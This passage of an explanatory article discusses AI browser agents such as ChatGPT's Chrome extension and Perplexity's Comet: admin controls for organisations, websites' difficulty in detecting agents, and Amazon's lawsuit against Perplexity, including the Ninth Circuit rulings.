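More recent guidance favours restricting access over a complete ban. Digital Matters, writing for charities and associations in October 2026, advised organisations without OpenAI's site rules to block the extension on donor, payment and payroll sites through Chrome's policy. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* describes lists of allowed and blocked sites that apply to both the Claude extension and the browser in the Claude desktop app. Anthropic recommends starting with a short list of trusted sites and a small group of employees. Its extension is on by default for Team plans and off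 by default for Enterprise plans.

Anthropic's advice to adopt gradually is sound, though the company has a commercial interest in giving it. A ban still makes sense for an organisation that can't manage its employees' browsers, or where nearly every tab contains confidential records. Elsewhere, a ban may push employees to paste company data into personal accounts. A short list of allowed sites would let employees use the extension for low-risk work and keep it away from the systems where a mistake would do the most harm.

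### Why websites struggle to recognise the agent

When ChatGPT works through the extension, the website receives requests from the user's own copy of Chrome, with the usual IP address and login cookies. The site may detect unusually fast typing or a strange pattern of clicks, but password managers and accessibility software can also cause unusual activity.

Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell bots which pages to avoid. In 2025, Digiday reported that Amazon had added bots from Meta, Google and others to its file. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* covers a similar move against OpenAI. The file is meant for programs that fetch pages themselves, and Chrome doesn't check it when a user opens a page, with or without an extension.

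An agent could identify itself in the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to a website to identify its software. This only works if the developer cooperates. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block its agent.

Rijo warns that an AI assistant may increasingly do the reading and submit forms in place of a person. A contractor might receive more enquiries that are complete and polite but come from people who haven't read the website. Tests meant to block bots won't reliably help, because the person who started the task can solve the puzzle and let ChatGPT continue. A confirmation email or phone call is a better check because it tests whether the person really wants a quotation.

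Advertising figures can also become misleading. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 visits and 20 sales, a rate of 2%. If ChatGPT made 200 of those visits in background tabs to compare prices, and bought nothing, the 20 sales came from the other 800 visits, a rate of 2.5%. The shop might therefore underestimate how often its page persuades people to buy. An advertiser could also pay for adverts that loaded in a tab nobody looked at. Chat mode distorts the figures less, because the user has usually opened the pages already. It isn't clear how large the effect is in practice.

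Websites can also restrict agents through their terms of service. Amazon's terms prohibit robots and similar tools for gathering data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). A customer who uses an agent could therefore break terms they accepted but probably never read.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The leading US dispute over such agents is Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

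Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 in damage. Customer Experience Dive reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of putting customer data at risk and misusing benefits meant for Prime members, and that it sought compensation as well as a court order.

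In the first ruling, in March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge found that a customer's permission didn't replace Amazon's. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused it about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

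On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how much the result depended on the way Comet works:

1. The browser on the user's computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions.
4. The assistant carries out the instructions on the page.

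Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's in this process. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with help from the assistant, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken either law. They also noted that the federal law is a criminal law, so under Amazon's interpretation customers might have faced criminal liability for helping Perplexity get in.

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two hacking laws. It left open other claims, such as trespass or interference with a contract. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had called the district judge's ruling "shockingly poor". In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) took the appeal decision as agreement, which is a little too strong for the whole dispute.

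Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September and now relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that the company's own servers contradicted. If the court's description of how Comet works turns out to be wrong, the August ruling will lose much of its force. The case was still undecided at that point.

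Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before filing the amended complaint. It told Muse users in a popup that access by an unauthorised agent broke the terms Amazon's customers had accepted. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. The block shows that a website can sometimes detect an agent that doesn't identify itself, though this may be harder when the agent works in the customer's usual browser.

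### May a user delegate access to an account?

Perplexity accused Amazon of denying people the right to have an assistant act for them. It also said that Comet keeps login details only on the user's device, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). The digital rights group EFF supported Perplexity in court and argued that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. People already let an assistant book their flights or an accountant file their taxes, and most businesses accept this.

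Amazon argues that an account involves two parties and the customer can't give permission for both, so Amazon can still refuse an agent the customer has allowed. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Stockopedia reports that during the appeal, Circuit Judge Eric Tung suggested the user could be giving Perplexity a key, with Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers.

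The gym comparison fits some websites better than others. An online exam or a medical declaration depends on who is answering, so the user shouldn't hand it to an agent. It doesn't matter who places an order for batteries, as long as the customer pays and accepts responsibility for mistakes. Even then, Amazon has a reasonable interest in security and refunds, but it also has a commercial interest in shoppers seeing its adverts. Perplexity says the adverts are the real reason for the lawsuit. FindLaw reports that Amazon disputes this and says it worries about a worse shopping experience.

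Requiring agents to identify themselves would be a fair compromise in principle. A shop could then ask for confirmation of large orders and exclude agents from its advertising figures. But it could also use the identification to block every agent except its own. Developers have little reason to accept the requirement unless there are limits on blocking, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't provide any.

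### How far the case applies to OpenAI's extension

OpenAI's extension works much like Comet's assistant. In both, the page loads in the user's browser and the company's servers send the model's instructions. If OpenAI's servers don't contact the website during this process, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning should protect the company from the same hacking claims. Wilson Sonsini advises developers not to connect their servers directly to the websites their agents use.

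ChatGPT's cloud browser has such a connection because it runs on OpenAI's servers and loads websites from there. The ruling therefore gives OpenAI much less protection for the cloud browser than for the extension, even when both do the same task for the same customer. The cloud browser is often safer for the user, so the law may end up favouring the riskier design.

The ruling also leaves users of the extension with some risk. It binds only federal courts in the western US, and it doesn't prevent a website from enforcing its terms. A shop that detects ChatGPT could show a warning like the one for Muse, or perhaps close the customer's account. Anyone who depends on an account for business should read the website's rules on automated tools before letting ChatGPT operate it.

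An employee has even less freedom to delegate than Comet's users, who were shopping with their own accounts, because a login to a payroll system usually belongs to the employer. The Ninth Circuit's decision that the user accesses the website doesn't give an employee permission to share what is on it.
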